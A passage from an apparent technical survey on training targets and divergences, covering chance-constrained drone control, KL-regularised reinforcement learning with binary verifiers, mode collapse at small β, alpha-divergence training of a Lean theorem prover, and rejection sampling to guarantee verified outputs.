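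Van de Laar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated drone that has to stay above a height of 1 in a random vertical wind. The agent knows its height, the expected wind and how much the wind varies, and plans one step ahead. The method caps the chance of being below the height limit at 1% at each step. For comparison, a second agent has an ordinary preference distribution, a Gaussian centred at a height of 2 with 1% of its probability below the limit. They ran each agent 10,000 times, with a downdraught for part of each run.

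The agent with the chance constraint mostly kept its failure rate below 1%. The other agent's failure rate was consistently above 1%, although its preferences gave unsafe heights a probability of only 1%. This is probably because it aims for a height of 2, but the wind's standard deviation is 0.45, slightly larger than the 0.43 in its preferences. The drone therefore ends up too low about 1.3% of the time. To meet the 1% cap, it would have to aim for about 2.04.

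The agent with the chance constraint did nothing when it was high enough to be safe, while the agent with the Gaussian preference flew back down whenever it was above 2. A Gaussian centred at 2 gives heights of 1 and 3 the same density, so it discourages flying well above the limit as much as flying at the limit. The designer wanted only to keep the drone from getting too low, but the preference distribution also specified how high it should usually be.

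A cap can also be very strict. With a cap of 10⁻¹⁶, the drone would have to aim for a height of about 4.7, whereas a preference probability of 10⁻¹⁶ would only set a finite penalty for being too low.

The 1% cap applies to each step separately. If failures were independent, a drone with a 1% chance of failing at each of 20 steps would have an 18% chance of failing at least once. Van de Laar and colleagues also found that the agent can exceed the cap when it has other preferences. When they added a strong preference for small movements, the drone corrected its height more gradually and violated the constraint for longer.

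## A language model whose target excludes every wrong answer

Developers often train language models on mathematics and programming problems because software can check the answers. This software, called a verifier, scores each answer 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, and training makes correct answers more likely. If the goal is a model that is never wrong, the target distribution gives every wrong answer probability zero.

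In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Marc Dymetman studies this target and the softer one that the usual training method pursues. Dymetman also tries to explain a side effect of such training. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call this effect a paradox in *The Choice of Divergence*, because training often makes a single attempt more likely to succeed but makes it less likely that at least one of many attempts will.

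### The filtered model

The base model is the language model before this training. It gives each answer y a probability a(y), and its answers are correct with total probability A. The filtered model keeps the correct answers, drops the rest and rescales:

p\*(y) = a(y)·v(y)/A,

where v(y) is the verifier's score. Suppose there are five possible answers with base probabilities (0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25, 0.25), and only the first three are correct. Then A is 0.5 and the filtered model is (0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0). The correct answers keep their relative probabilities.

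The verifier's scores alone do not single out this distribution. A model that always gives the first answer has an average score of 1, and so does the filtered model, along with every other distribution over the three correct answers. What distinguishes the filtered model is that it stays closest to the base model. For any q that is always right,

KL(q||a) = KL(q||p\*) + log(1/A),

so the distance from the base model is smallest when q equals p\*. That smallest distance is finite, at 0.69 nats in the example and 2.3 nats for a base model that is right 10% of the time.

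However, developers can't use reverse KL to train a language model towards the filtered model. A standard language model writes an answer one token at a time and gives every possible token a positive probability at each step. The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so every wrong answer has a positive probability and the reverse KL is infinite, as it was for the parcel robot on the wet floor.

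### Softening the verifier

The usual training objective avoids the infinity by measuring the distance from the base model. It maximises

(average of v under q) − β·KL(q||a),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. This objective has a target distribution of its own, which multiplies the base probability of each correct answer by exp(1/β), leaves the wrong answers alone, and rescales:

p_β(y) = a(y)·exp(v(y)/β)/Z, with Z = (1 − A) + A·exp(1/β).

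To see the connection, take the logarithm of p_β, which is log a(y) + v(y)/β − log Z, and put it into the formula for reverse KL:

KL(q||p_β) = KL(q||a) − (average of v under q)/β + log Z.

Multiplying by −β gives the training objective minus a constant, β·log Z. The policy that maximizes the objective therefore also minimizes the reverse KL to p_β. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) presents the same result and credits it to earlier work. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) derives it from a more general formula.

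For the five answers and a β of 0.455, exp(1/β) is 9 and the softened target is (0.18, 0.396, 0.324, 0.05, 0.05). Wrong answers now have a finite penalty, and the correct ones keep their relative probabilities.

Softening the target this way is a form of smoothing. The softened target equals (1 − e)·p\* + e·a with e = 1/Z, so it mixes the filtered model with the base model instead of with a uniform distribution. As with other smoothed targets, a policy must sometimes be wrong to get a perfect score. In the example, it must give wrong answers 10% of the time, and the filtered model, which is never wrong, gets a worse score of 0.105 nats.

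Lowering β reduces this fault, but the two directions of KL behave differently as β approaches zero. Forward KL from the filtered model to the softened target is

KL(p\*||p_β) = log(1 + ((1 − A)/A)·exp(−1/β)),

which goes to zero. Reverse KL, from the softened target to the filtered model, stays infinite at every positive β, because the softened target always gives wrong answers some probability. Dymetman proves both statements. The softened target gets as close as anyone likes to the filtered model by one measure while remaining infinitely far away by the other.

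Power tempering would have kept the filtered model's zeros, so the infinity would have remained. It would also have changed the relative probabilities of the correct answers, which softening preserves.

### Choosing β from a target accuracy

The value of β says little by itself about how often the model should be right. Dymetman suggests choosing μ, the share of correct answers in the softened target, and calculating β from

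1/β = log(μ/(1 − μ)) + log((1 − A)/A).

The right-hand side is the log-odds of a correct answer in the target minus the log-odds in the base model. The table gives the β needed for three target accuracies.

| Target accuracy | Base model right 10% of the time | Base model right 50% of the time | Base model right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.23 | 0.45 | infinite |
| 99% | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
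| 99.9% | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.21 |

The infinite entry means the base model already meets the target. A developer can estimate A by running the verifier on a batch of the base model's answers.

The same β therefore gives different target accuracies for different base models and different questions. With β at 0.23, the target accuracy is 90% on a question that the base model answers correctly 10% of the time, about 99% on one it answers correctly half the time, and 7% or 8% on one it answers correctly once in a thousand attempts.

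Developers often use much smaller values. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a β of 0.001 for training DeepSeek's reasoning models. If the base model is right 10% of the time, the softened target gives all wrong answers a combined probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁴³⁴. The training software never calculates such a small number, because it works with the score and the logarithm of q/a, which are both finite.

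DeepSeek's training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), also differs from the formula in ways that make the target even sharper. It samples several answers to each question and divides their rewards by the standard deviation within the group. When one answer in ten is correct, this widens the gap between right and wrong answers' rewards from 1 to 3.3, which has the same effect as dividing β by 3.3. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) analyses GRPO with this rescaling and shows that the success rate it settles at still depends on both β and the starting model.

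DeepSeek also replaced the base model in the penalty with the latest trained model every 400 steps, so one training run of 10,400 steps had 26 stages. Softening twice at the same β is equivalent to softening once at half that β. If the model had matched its target at every stage, the final target would have been the one for a β of about 0.00004, even without the rescaling.

### Why a small β can narrow the answers

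A very small β looks ideal on paper, since it brings the softened target close to the filtered model. Dymetman argues that it can have the opposite effect on a model that cannot match the target exactly. For any two policies q and q′ that are right with probabilities μ and μ′,

KL(q||p_β) − KL(q′||p_β) = [KL(q||a) − KL(q′||a)] − (μ − μ′)/β.

The first bracket compares their distances from the base model and does not depend on β. The last term compares their accuracy and grows as β shrinks. A difference of one percentage point in accuracy contributes 0.1 nats when β is 0.1 and 10 nats when β is 0.001.

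In the example with five answers, suppose one policy samples from the filtered model 93% of the time and is wrong otherwise. Another is right 98% of the time but gives the third answer in 88% of its attempts. The first policy is much closer to the filtered model. Its total variation distance from that model, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of answers, is 0.07, compared with 0.54 for the second. But the second policy scores higher on the objective when β is below about 0.064, because it is right slightly more often.

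If the filtered model were available, it would beat both. A problem arises when a model can vary some features of its answers but not others. Suppose the base model uses two methods equally often, and method A gives a correct answer 90% of the time and method B 80%. The filtered model drops the failed attempts and keeps nearly equal shares of both methods. If training can change how often the model uses each method but can't make it better at carrying them out, the best share for each method is proportional to exp(success rate/β).

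| β | Method A's share in the softened target | Method A's share in the limited model's best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.7% | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 52.9% | 73.1% |
| 0.01 | 52.9% | 99.995% |
| 0.001 | 52.9% | all but about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |

The limited model gains five percentage points of accuracy but loses method B, so extra attempts no longer help with any questions that only method B can solve. This is mode collapse, in which a trained policy concentrates on a few of the many acceptable outcomes.

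In *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) prove a general result of this kind for groups of similar solutions, which they call strategies. If the best strategy's reward exceeds the second-best's by a large enough multiple of β, the optimal policy puts nearly all its probability on the best one. A fixed KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty can't always prevent this.

To match the filtered model, a real language model would have to adjust each token's probability according to how likely the answer is to end up correct after that token. Dymetman cites earlier proofs that, for some base models and fairly simple verifiers, no standard language model can do this. Memorising one correct answer is much easier, since the model only has to learn which token comes next at each step.

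The comparison formula is exact, and so are the results about the softened target and the link between β and accuracy. The claim that a limited model's most accurate policies tend to be narrow rests on observations about how language models work, so Dymetman calls mode collapse at small β "a qualitative prediction" and tests it on an example small enough to calculate exactly.

### An experiment with 27 sequences

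Each answer in the experiment is a sequence of three tokens, each of which is 0, 1 or 2, so there are 27 possible sequences. The verifier accepts a sequence if its first and last tokens are the same, so nine are correct. The base model chooses each token using all the earlier ones, with mildly uneven random probabilities, and produces a correct sequence about 35% of the time. The trained policy is a bigram model, which chooses each token using only the one immediately before it, so it can't use the first token when choosing the last.

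Dymetman trained the policy by gradient ascent on the usual objective, calculating every probability and gradient exactly instead of estimating them from samples.

| 1/β | Entropy (nats) | Most probable sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.52 | 000: 37%, with the rest spread widely |
| 5 | 1.10 | 000: 63%, 111: 20%, 222: 14% |
| 10 | 0.22 | 000: 97%, 020: 1.7%, 010: 0.5% |
| 20 | 0.06 | 000: 99.3% |
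| 100 | 0.04 | 000: 99.6% |

When 1/β is 5, three sequences have 97% of the probability, and when it is 10, a single sequence does. The filtered model is far more varied, with an entropy of about 2.0 nats out of a maximum of 2.2 for nine sequences. The trained policy's total variation distance from the filtered model ends up near 0.67, although Dymetman found another bigram policy with a distance of about 0.37. The pattern was the same for eight randomly generated base models. With β at 0.02, the trained policies were right 99.6% of the time on average, and their average distance from the filtered model was 0.70.

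The bigram policy leaves out most of the correct sequences because it chooses each token based only on the one before it. To always be right, the middle token must determine the correct last token, which is possible only if each middle token always follows the same first token. There are three possible middle tokens, so a bigram policy that is never wrong can produce at most three of the nine correct sequences.

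The short memory does not explain the final step from three sequences to one. Between two policies that are always right, the one closer to the base model scores higher on the objective, whatever the value of β. The sequences 000, 111 and 222 have about 51% of the filtered model's probability, and 000 alone has about a third. A policy that used all three in proportion to their probabilities would be about 0.4 nats closer to the base model than one that used only 000. The objective multiplies this advantage by β, so when β is 0.01 it adds only as much as 0.004 of a correct answer. Gradient ascent ended at a policy that scores lower on the objective than one the bigram model could have approached.

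The alternatives have drawbacks too. Dymetman also found the bigram policy with the lowest forward KL from the filtered model. Its forward KL is about 1.0 nats, compared with 6.3 for the collapsed policy, but it is right only 39% of the time. That is hardly better than the base model, which is right 35% of the time and has a forward KL of log(1/0.35), or 1.05 nats. The policy with a total variation distance of 0.37 must be right at least 63% of the time, because the distance can't be smaller than the share of wrong answers. The collapsed policy is almost never wrong, so it could still be a reasonable choice for someone who needs one correct answer, but not for someone who can check many attempts and wants different solutions.

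### Collapse without a limited model

Dymetman also tried a policy that used both earlier tokens, so it could represent the filtered model and every softened target, but it also collapsed when β was small. The softened target is the unique best solution for this policy, so the collapse came from the path gradient ascent took. Large early gains in accuracy pushed the policy towards a single sequence before it got near the filtered model. Starting from a policy already trained with a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse. The paper mentions this result only briefly and gives no figures for it.

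*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) describes a mechanism that could produce this effect. Under gradient ascent on the average reward alone, each outcome's logit (the number that the model exponentiates and rescales to get a probability) rises at a rate equal to the outcome's current probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. If two answers are equally good, the logit of the more common one therefore rises faster.

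Suppose a model can give three answers. Two are correct, with probabilities of 6% and 4%, and the third is wrong. The more common correct answer initially makes up 60% of correct answers. Under Sinha and colleagues' equation, its share rises to about 82% when the model's accuracy reaches 90%, and to about 92% at 99% accuracy, even though the verifier scores both correct answers the same. The drift slows as wrong answers disappear, because correct answers then earn little more than the average reward.

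A KL penalty pulls the two answers back towards their original ratio, but the pull is proportional to β. Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each reward by the current frequency of its outcome, which makes equally good answers equally common. In a grid task with several equally good outcomes, this reduced the distance from the desired distribution about ninefold compared with GRPO in two dimensions, but only by about 29% in four. The method's target also differs from the filtered model, which keeps the base model's preferences among correct answers.

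### When the target itself is narrow

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue instead, in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, that the softened target is often already concentrated, so a model can lose diversity by matching it correctly. Answers with equal rewards keep the base model's relative probabilities at every β. If the base model gives one correct answer 9.9% of the time and another 0.1%, the softened target still favours the first by 99 to 1.

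Unequal rewards make the target much narrower. If β is 0.001 and two answers have equal base probabilities, an answer with a reward 0.1 higher becomes about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. Using only a yes-or-no verifier avoids this, but developers often add other rewards, such as one for following a required format.

GX-Chen and colleagues propose giving rarer correct answers a slightly higher reward. In the 99-to-1 example, a bonus of β·log 99 for the rarer answer would make the two answers equally likely. When β is 0.001, this bonus is less than half a percent of the reward for a correct answer. They report that the change improved quality and diversity in language models and in models that design molecules.

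This explanation and Dymetman's are compatible, but their predictions differ. If a narrow target is the whole problem, a trained model should be about as varied as the filtered model. In the experiment with 27 sequences, the trained model was far less varied, so a narrow target can't explain that collapse. To tell the two causes apart in a real language model, researchers would have to compare the trained model's answers with only the base model's correct answers, because a loss of variety relative to all of the base model's answers could come from either cause.

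*Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (Li, Zheng et al., 2026) made this kind of comparison using small neural networks trained on artificial sequences. Each answer was a single token, and all tokens in the same class earned the same reward. With β at 0.04 or more, the trained networks closely reproduced the base model's preferences within each class. Without a KL penalty, the probability within each class collapsed onto one token. For GRPO, the change happened somewhere between β = 0.003 and β = 0.02.

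A one-token answer requires no coordination between tokens, so these networks could probably represent their targets. The collapse at low β therefore looks more like Dymetman's second experiment, in which the search went wrong, than like the bigram experiment. DeepSeek's β of 0.001 is below the range where the change happened, but the threshold may be different for long answers and other reward scales. Li, Zheng and colleagues report that most current training recipes use no KL penalty. When they trained open language models with GRPO, the models again kept to the base model's preferences among equally rewarded answers only when there was a penalty.

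### Keeping the penalty for the start of training

Developers have reason to keep β low, since *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that a weak KL penalty, or none, can improve performance in mathematics. A penalty also doesn't guarantee stable training. Huang and colleagues trained models from the Qwen and Phi families with five methods, including GRPO with a KL penalty, and accuracy eventually fell sharply with every method. This was worse than the collapse in Dymetman's experiment, where the policy became narrow but stayed accurate.

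Huang and colleagues attribute the fall in accuracy to the loss of alternative strategies. Their method prompts the model to try several approaches to each problem during training and keeps any one approach from improving much faster than the others. The method remained stable in their runs and was more accurate than the other methods on mathematics, science and programming tests.

Another option is to lower β in stages, which resembles Dymetman's warm start. *ReToolSQL* (2026) did this with a small Gemma model that learned to turn questions into database queries. In a first run with no KL penalty, the model's entropy collapsed and its accuracy levelled off. In a second run, β was 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and zero after that. Entropy fell more slowly, and accuracy kept improving well past the point where it had levelled off in the first run, even though the last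 stage had no penalty to preserve variety.

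## Training a theorem prover with divergences that stay finite

The usual training objective avoids an infinite penalty by softening the filtered model so that wrong answers keep a small target probability. A developer can instead keep the zeros and choose a divergence that stays finite when the model gives a wrong answer. Kruszewski and colleagues did this with a language model that writes mathematical proofs.

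The proofs are in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. A wrong proof does little harm because the checker rejects it, and a prover can make hundreds of attempts at one theorem. Some theorems may be provable only with an unusual argument, so a prover that has narrowed to a few kinds of proof wastes most of those attempts.

### The price of leakage

In the f-divergences that Agarwal and colleagues used for goal-reaching agents, each unit of leakage, L, has a fixed price. When the target allows several outcomes, the divergence of q from p is

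D = Σ p(x)·f(q(x)/p(x)) + f′(∞)·L,

where the sum covers only the outcomes in the support and f′(∞) is the price.

Penalties per unit of leakage are comparable only under a common convention for choosing f. Adding a multiple of (t − 1) to f(t) changes this penalty but not the divergence, because the change in the sum over the support exactly offsets the change in the total leakage penalty. The work on goal-reaching agents used a version of forward KL with a penalty of zero per unit. Kruszewski and colleagues choose f so that its slope is zero at t = 1, which makes the penalty per unit for forward KL equal to 1.

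They use the alpha-divergences, a family with one setting, α, between 0 and 1:

D_α(q, p) = (1 − Σ q(x)^α · p(x)^(1−α)) / (α(1 − α)).

The formula approaches forward KL as α goes to 0 and reverse KL as α goes to 1. The penalty for leakage is 1/(1 − α), which is 2 at α = 0.5, 10 at α = 0.9, 1,000 at α = 0.999 and infinite at α = 1.

In the paper's example, a model can give three answers, of which the second is wrong. The target is the filtered model, (0.5, 0, 0.5), and the policy is (0.33, 0.34, 0.33). The leakage is the policy's probability of giving the wrong answer, 0.34. At α = 0.5, the leakage adds 2 × 0.34 = 0.68 to the divergence. The policy also gives the two correct answers less often than the target specifies, which adds 0.07, so the divergence is 0.75. At α = 0.9, the leakage adds 3.40 and the divergence is 3.47. At α = 1, the divergence is infinite.

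### Separating wrong answers from narrow ones

Kruszewski and colleagues prove that an alpha-divergence splits into two parts when the target has zeros:

D_α(q, p) = (1 − S^α)/(α(1 − α)) + S^α · D_α(q_S, p).

Here S is the chance of a correct answer, and q_S is the policy's distribution over answers given that it answers correctly. This result is called the support decomposition. In the proof, wrong answers drop out of the sum in the definition because they have p(x) = 0. For correct answers, q(x) equals S·q_S(x), so a factor of S^α comes out of the sum, and rearranging gives the result.

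The first part penalises wrong answers, and the second penalises favouring some correct answers over others. As α approaches 0, the first part becomes −log S and the formula reduces to the earlier split of the parking robot's forward KL into failure and uneven coverage.

The policy (0.33, 0.34, 0.33) gives the two correct answers equally often, as the target does, so the second part is zero. The first part is (1 − √0.66)/0.25 = 0.75 at α = 0.5, which matches the earlier total. The table compares this policy with two others that give correct answers more often but split them less evenly.

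| Policy | Chance of a correct answer | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 | α = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.33, 0.34, 0.33) | 66% | 0.42 | 0.75 | 3.47 | 34.07 |
| (0.80, 0.10, 0.10) | 90% | 0.57 | 0.58 | 1.33 | 10.32 |
| (0.01, 0.10, 0.89) | 90% | 1.67 | 1.05 | 1.61 | 10.58 |

The paper prints 1.78 for the last policy at α = 0.9, but its formula gives 1.61, which doesn't change the ranking. The even policy has the lowest divergence when α is below about 0.29, and the policy (0.80, 0.10, 0.10) has the lowest above that.

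As α approaches 1, the first part grows roughly as (1 − S)/(1 − α), while the second stays finite. Once α is close enough to 1, the more accurate policy therefore always scores better, and the fit among correct answers matters only between equally accurate policies. 1 − α thus behaves much like β in the usual objective. One percentage point of accuracy is worth about 10 nats at α = 0.999, as it was at β = 0.001. Moving α close to 1 should therefore bring back mode collapse.

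One advantage of a finite penalty over smoothing is that the target still gives wrong answers zero probability, so only a policy that is never wrong gets a perfect score. The parcel robot with the smoothed target had to break 1% of its parcels to get a perfect score. With an alpha-divergence and the original target, it would break none if it could split its deliveries evenly without breakage.

If it can't, it will still accept breakage for the sake of evenness. It chooses the careful policy (0.9, 0.1, 0) over the shortcut that breaks one parcel in a hundred only when α is above about 0.973, a penalty of 37. For a shortcut that breaks one in ten thousand, α has to be above about 0.9997. The designer can set such a penalty directly, whereas deterring the same risk with a floor required one as low as about 10⁻¹⁶⁰³. But with any finite penalty, the robot will still accept some sufficiently small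 risks.

### The score for each proof

During training, the prover writes several proofs of each theorem, and the checker marks them. Each proof y then gets a score of

(p(y)/q(y))^(1−α) − 1,

so every wrong proof scores −1. The training method subtracts the average score of the other attempts at the same theorem, and makes proofs with above-average scores more likely.

The table shows the score for a correct proof that the prover writes ten times as often as the target specifies, and for one that it writes a hundredth as often.

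| α | Correct, ten times too common | Correct, matching the target | Correct, a hundred times too rare | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.90 | 0 | 99 | −1 |
| 0.25 | −0.82 | 0 | 30.6 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −0.68 | 0 | 9.0 | −1 |
| 0.9 | −0.21 | 0 | 0.58 | −1 |
| 0.999 | −0.002 | 0 | 0.005 | −1 |

At α = 0.999, the method rewards all correct proofs almost equally. At α = 0, a correct proof that is far too common scores barely higher than a wrong one, and a rare correct proof scores far higher than both.

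A low α also gives more weight to hard theorems. At the start of training, the prover is the base model, so p(y)/q(y) for a correct proof is 1 divided by the base model's success rate. If the base model proves a theorem once in ten attempts, a correct proof scores 10 points more than a wrong one at α = 0 but only about 1 point more at α = 0.999.

These large scores can destabilise training. Kruszewski and colleagues report that the method is unstable for α of about 0.5 or less without a cap on the scores, so they capped them at 10 in every run. At α = 0, the cap takes effect when a correct proof is more than 11 times too rare, and at α = 0.5 the threshold is 121 times. Close to α = 1, the cap hardly ever matters. Because of the cap, the run labelled α = 0 gives the rarest correct proofs less weight than forward KL would, so it does not minimise forward KL exactly.

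*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) describes the same difficulty with forward KL, whose gradient contains the ratio p/q and can grow without limit as q approaches zero. Its method instead minimizes the mean squared error between target and model probabilities, computed only within each group of sampled answers. Forward KL's penalty for wrong answers is finite, but without a cap or a substitute like this one, a correct answer that the model has almost stopped giving could produce a very large gradient.

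To calculate p(y), the developer also needs the base model's success rate on each theorem. Kruszewski and colleagues estimated this rate from 128 attempts and set it to one in 10,000 for theorems the base model never proved. Estimating it from four attempts during training worked about as well.

### Results on 200 theorems

The base model was a version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 with seven billion parameters. Kruszewski and colleagues trained it on about 10,000 problems from Lean Workbook, a public collection, for 200 steps of 512 proofs each. They then tested each trained prover on 200 other problems, allowing 256 attempts per problem.

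The plain GRPO run had no KL penalty. One variant had a strong KL penalty, and another had a very weak one (β = 0.001) and a bonus for unlikely proofs. The last column measures how varied the provers were in their choice of premises, the earlier results that a proof relies on.

| Prover | Success on one attempt | Success within 256 attempts | Theorems proved | Variety of premises (entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
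| Base model | 55.3% | 86.5% | 173 | 4.14 |
| GRPO | 70.0% | 81.0% | 162 | 2.60 |
| GRPO, KL penalty with β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% | 174 | 3.94 |
| GRPO, bonus for unlikely proofs | 67.7% | 86.0% | 172 | 3.23 |
| α = 0 | 61.8% | 88.0% | 176 | 3.90 |
| α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% | 177 | 3.87 |
| α = 0.5 | 62.8% | 86.5% | 173 | 3.86 |
| α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% | 172 | 3.47 |
| α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 163 | 2.54 |

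Training with GRPO raised the single-attempt success rate by almost 15 percentage points, but the resulting prover proved 11 fewer theorems than the base model. The base model overtook it at about 16 attempts per theorem. The prover trained at α = 0.999 behaved almost exactly like the GRPO prover, as the formula predicts. Lower values of α reduced single-attempt accuracy somewhat but preserved more of the base model's range of theorems.

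The losses were mainly on hard theorems, those the base model proved in fewer than a fifth of its attempts. After training with GRPO, or with α close to 1, the model failed to prove nearly half of these in 256 attempts. With α = 0.5, or with GRPO and a strong KL penalty, it failed on only two or three, but fewer theorems became easy. On one theorem that Kruszewski and colleagues examined closely, the GRPO-trained model produced 16 identical proofs.

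The differences in coverage at low α are small. The best prover leads the base model by two percentage points, or four theorems. Kruszewski and colleagues tested every pair of methods using a paired bootstrap with a 5% significance threshold. The bootstrap redraws the test problems many times to see whether a difference persists. A simple sign test can check the smallest gaps. Suppose the α = 0.25 prover proved four theorems that the base model missed, and missed none that the base model proved. Two equally good provers that differed on four theorems would still produce such a one-sided result one time in eight.

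Neighbouring values of α also gave quite different results. The prover proved 172 theorems when trained at α = 0.96, 163 at 0.97 and 167 at 0.98. The penalties for leakage in these runs are 25, 33 and 50, so most of the nine-theorem drop from 0.96 to 0.97 is probably chance. The paper's discussion describes α = 0.5 as the setting with the best coverage, but in the results table it ties with the base model. The 15-theorem gap between α = 0.25 and GRPO is much stronger evidence of a real effect, as is the steady rise in single-attempt success as α increases.

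The experiment is weaker evidence that developers need a new divergence. GRPO with an ordinary reverse-KL penalty and β = 0.1 came within 1.3 percentage points and three theorems of the α = 0.25 prover. GRPO with the bonus for unlikely proofs did about as well as α = 0.9. Kruszewski and colleagues tried 13 values of α but reported only one strong KL penalty, so a finer search over β might have closed the gap.

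They also do not know whether a low α helps by changing the best policy the model can represent or by changing the path training takes. They suggest raising α gradually during training to find out. If a prover that ends at a high α keeps its range, the path must matter, as it did when Dymetman started from a policy trained with a moderate β.

### Rehearsing problems the model has mastered

Li and colleagues, who described the paradox about single and repeated attempts, also replaced reverse KL, but they measured the divergence from the base model. Before training, they sampled eight answers to each problem and set aside the problems that the model nearly always solved. They trained the model for reward on the remaining problems, with no KL penalty. On the problems they had set aside, they trained it only to stay close to the base model, using either forward KL or the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

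With forward KL, this second part amounts to training the model on stored answers from the base model, so Li and colleagues compare it to rehearsal. They kept a mastered problem only if a further sampled answer was correct. The stored answers for those problems therefore come from the filtered model, and the forward-KL version has nearly the same target as Kruszewski and colleagues' method at α = 0.

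They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model, on the Bird dataset to write database queries. They tested it on other Bird problems, on a second query dataset, Spider, and on mathematics, which this training did not cover. The mathematics column averages six tests, with 8 to 64 attempts at each problem.

| Method | Bird, one attempt | Bird, 16 attempts | Spider, one attempt | Spider, 16 attempts | Mathematics |
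|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42.4% | 75.0% | 71.0% | 93.2% | 60.4% |
| GRPO without KL | 58.5% | 67.7% | 73.0% | 80.6% | 52.4% |
| Reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 71.0% | 80.6% | 48.5% |
| Forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 77.4% | 85.7% | 61.0% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 62.8% | 72.4% | 76.0% | 84.1% | 60.2% |

On Bird, reverse KL preserved success over 16 attempts as well as forward KL did. On Spider and mathematics, forward KL and Jensen–Shannon kept far more of the base model's ability than reverse KL did. No trained model in the table matched the base model over 16 attempts on either Bird or Spider.

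The reverse-KL model differed from the others in more than its divergence, because its penalty was part of ordinary training rather than a separate task on mastered problems. Li and colleagues also tried alpha-divergences on the mastered problems, which gives a fairer comparison. (Their α runs the other way, from 0 for reverse KL to 1 for forward KL.) As the divergence moved towards forward KL, success over 16 attempts on Spider rose from 80.1% to 82.5% and then 83.6%, so the choice of divergence seems to matter.

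Applying the Jensen–Shannon penalty to every problem, mastered or not, raised the success rate over 16 attempts on Bird to 76.6%, above the base model's. But the success rate on one attempt fell to 57.4%, below GRPO's. Li and colleagues suggest that on hard problems, the model could keep the penalty low by copying the one stored correct answer without learning to solve the problem.

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared forward and reverse KL as penalties in training a small Qwen model on mathematics. Reverse KL worked better here, probably because forward KL kept the model's answers more random than was useful.

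Huang and colleagues prove that a forward-KL penalty towards the base model can also fail to prevent collapse when β is small, but the collapse is much more gradual than with reverse KL. The limited model described earlier had two equally common methods, one right 90% of the time and the other 80%. At β = 0.001, reverse KL reduced the weaker method's share to about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, while their formula for forward KL leaves it at about 0.5%, which would give the model a 72% chance of trying that method at least once in 256 attempts.

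The support decomposition suggests another approach, in which the reward handles wrong answers and a divergence measures only the fit among correct ones. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this by applying forward KL to the two models' distributions over correct answers. Averaged over five runs, this kept more kinds of correct answer at high accuracy than penalties that applied forward KL, reverse KL or Jensen–Shannon to all answers.

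*Right in the Right Way* (2026) instead multiplies a model's success rate by a measure of how well its correct answers match human examples. The measure must be positive, since otherwise the model could improve its score by being right less often. The paper also recommends keeping each answer's score within fixed limits, partly because unlimited scores make training erratic, as they did for the theorem prover at low α.

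### Restoring exact zeros after training

When the penalty for wrong answers is finite, a model may produce some in exchange for a better match to the target elsewhere. The α = 0.25 prover was wrong in 38% of its attempts, compared with 28% at α = 0.999. Kruszewski and colleagues consider these errors harmless in theorem proving but acknowledge that they could matter if developers used the method to make a model follow rules of conduct.

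Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, address this by checking each answer before anyone sees it. Their method, GUARD, trains a model to approximate the filtered model, samples answers from it until the verifier accepts one, and returns that answer. Every answer it returns passes the verifier, however often the trained model is wrong. (Dymetman is an author of both papers.)

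Kim and colleagues argue that training alone cannot achieve this, because fine-tuning leaves every wrong answer with some probability. They also prove that, under the standard assumption that P ≠ NP, no practical language model can match the filtered model in every case. For example, a base model might write a logic puzzle followed by a proposed solution, which a verifier checks. The filtered model then writes only solvable puzzles. If a practical language model matched it, the probability it gave to a puzzle alone would reveal whether the puzzle was solvable. This would be a fast method for a problem that has none if P ≠ NP.

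A developer can create exact zeros by blocking forbidden words as the model writes, but this changes the distribution of the remaining texts. If the forbidden word is "malaria", a model filtered to exclude texts containing it would write fewer sentences that begin by warning about mosquitoes, because many of them lead to that word. A model with the word blocked would begin just as many such sentences but finish them differently.

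Rejecting whole answers avoids this distortion. Sampling from the base model and keeping only the correct answers gives exactly the filtered model. The drawback is the number of attempts per correct answer, which averages one divided by the base model's success rate. Training reduces that number but makes the match inexact. Kim and colleagues prove the support decomposition for α = 0, where forward KL is the sum of −log S and KL(p||q_S), and q_S is now the distribution of the accepted answers. Rejection removes the wrong answers, so leakage only increases computing time, with an average of 1/S attempts per accepted answer. The remaining term, KL(p||q_S), measures how far the accepted answers are from the filtered model. Reducing forward KL during training limits both the number of attempts and this mismatch.

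In one experiment, a small Gemma model had to write a 30-token text containing the word "amazing". The base model did so about once in 435 attempts. After training, it succeeded 41.6% of the time, or about once in 2.4 attempts. The accepted texts had a forward KL of 0.633 nats from the filtered model, while a program that added the word to the end of any text that lacked it had a forward KL of 6.06 nats.

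Training used 800,000 sampled texts. Afterwards, each accepted text took about 433 fewer attempts, so the attempts saved equaled the training samples after roughly 1,850 accepted texts, not counting the computation used to update the model.

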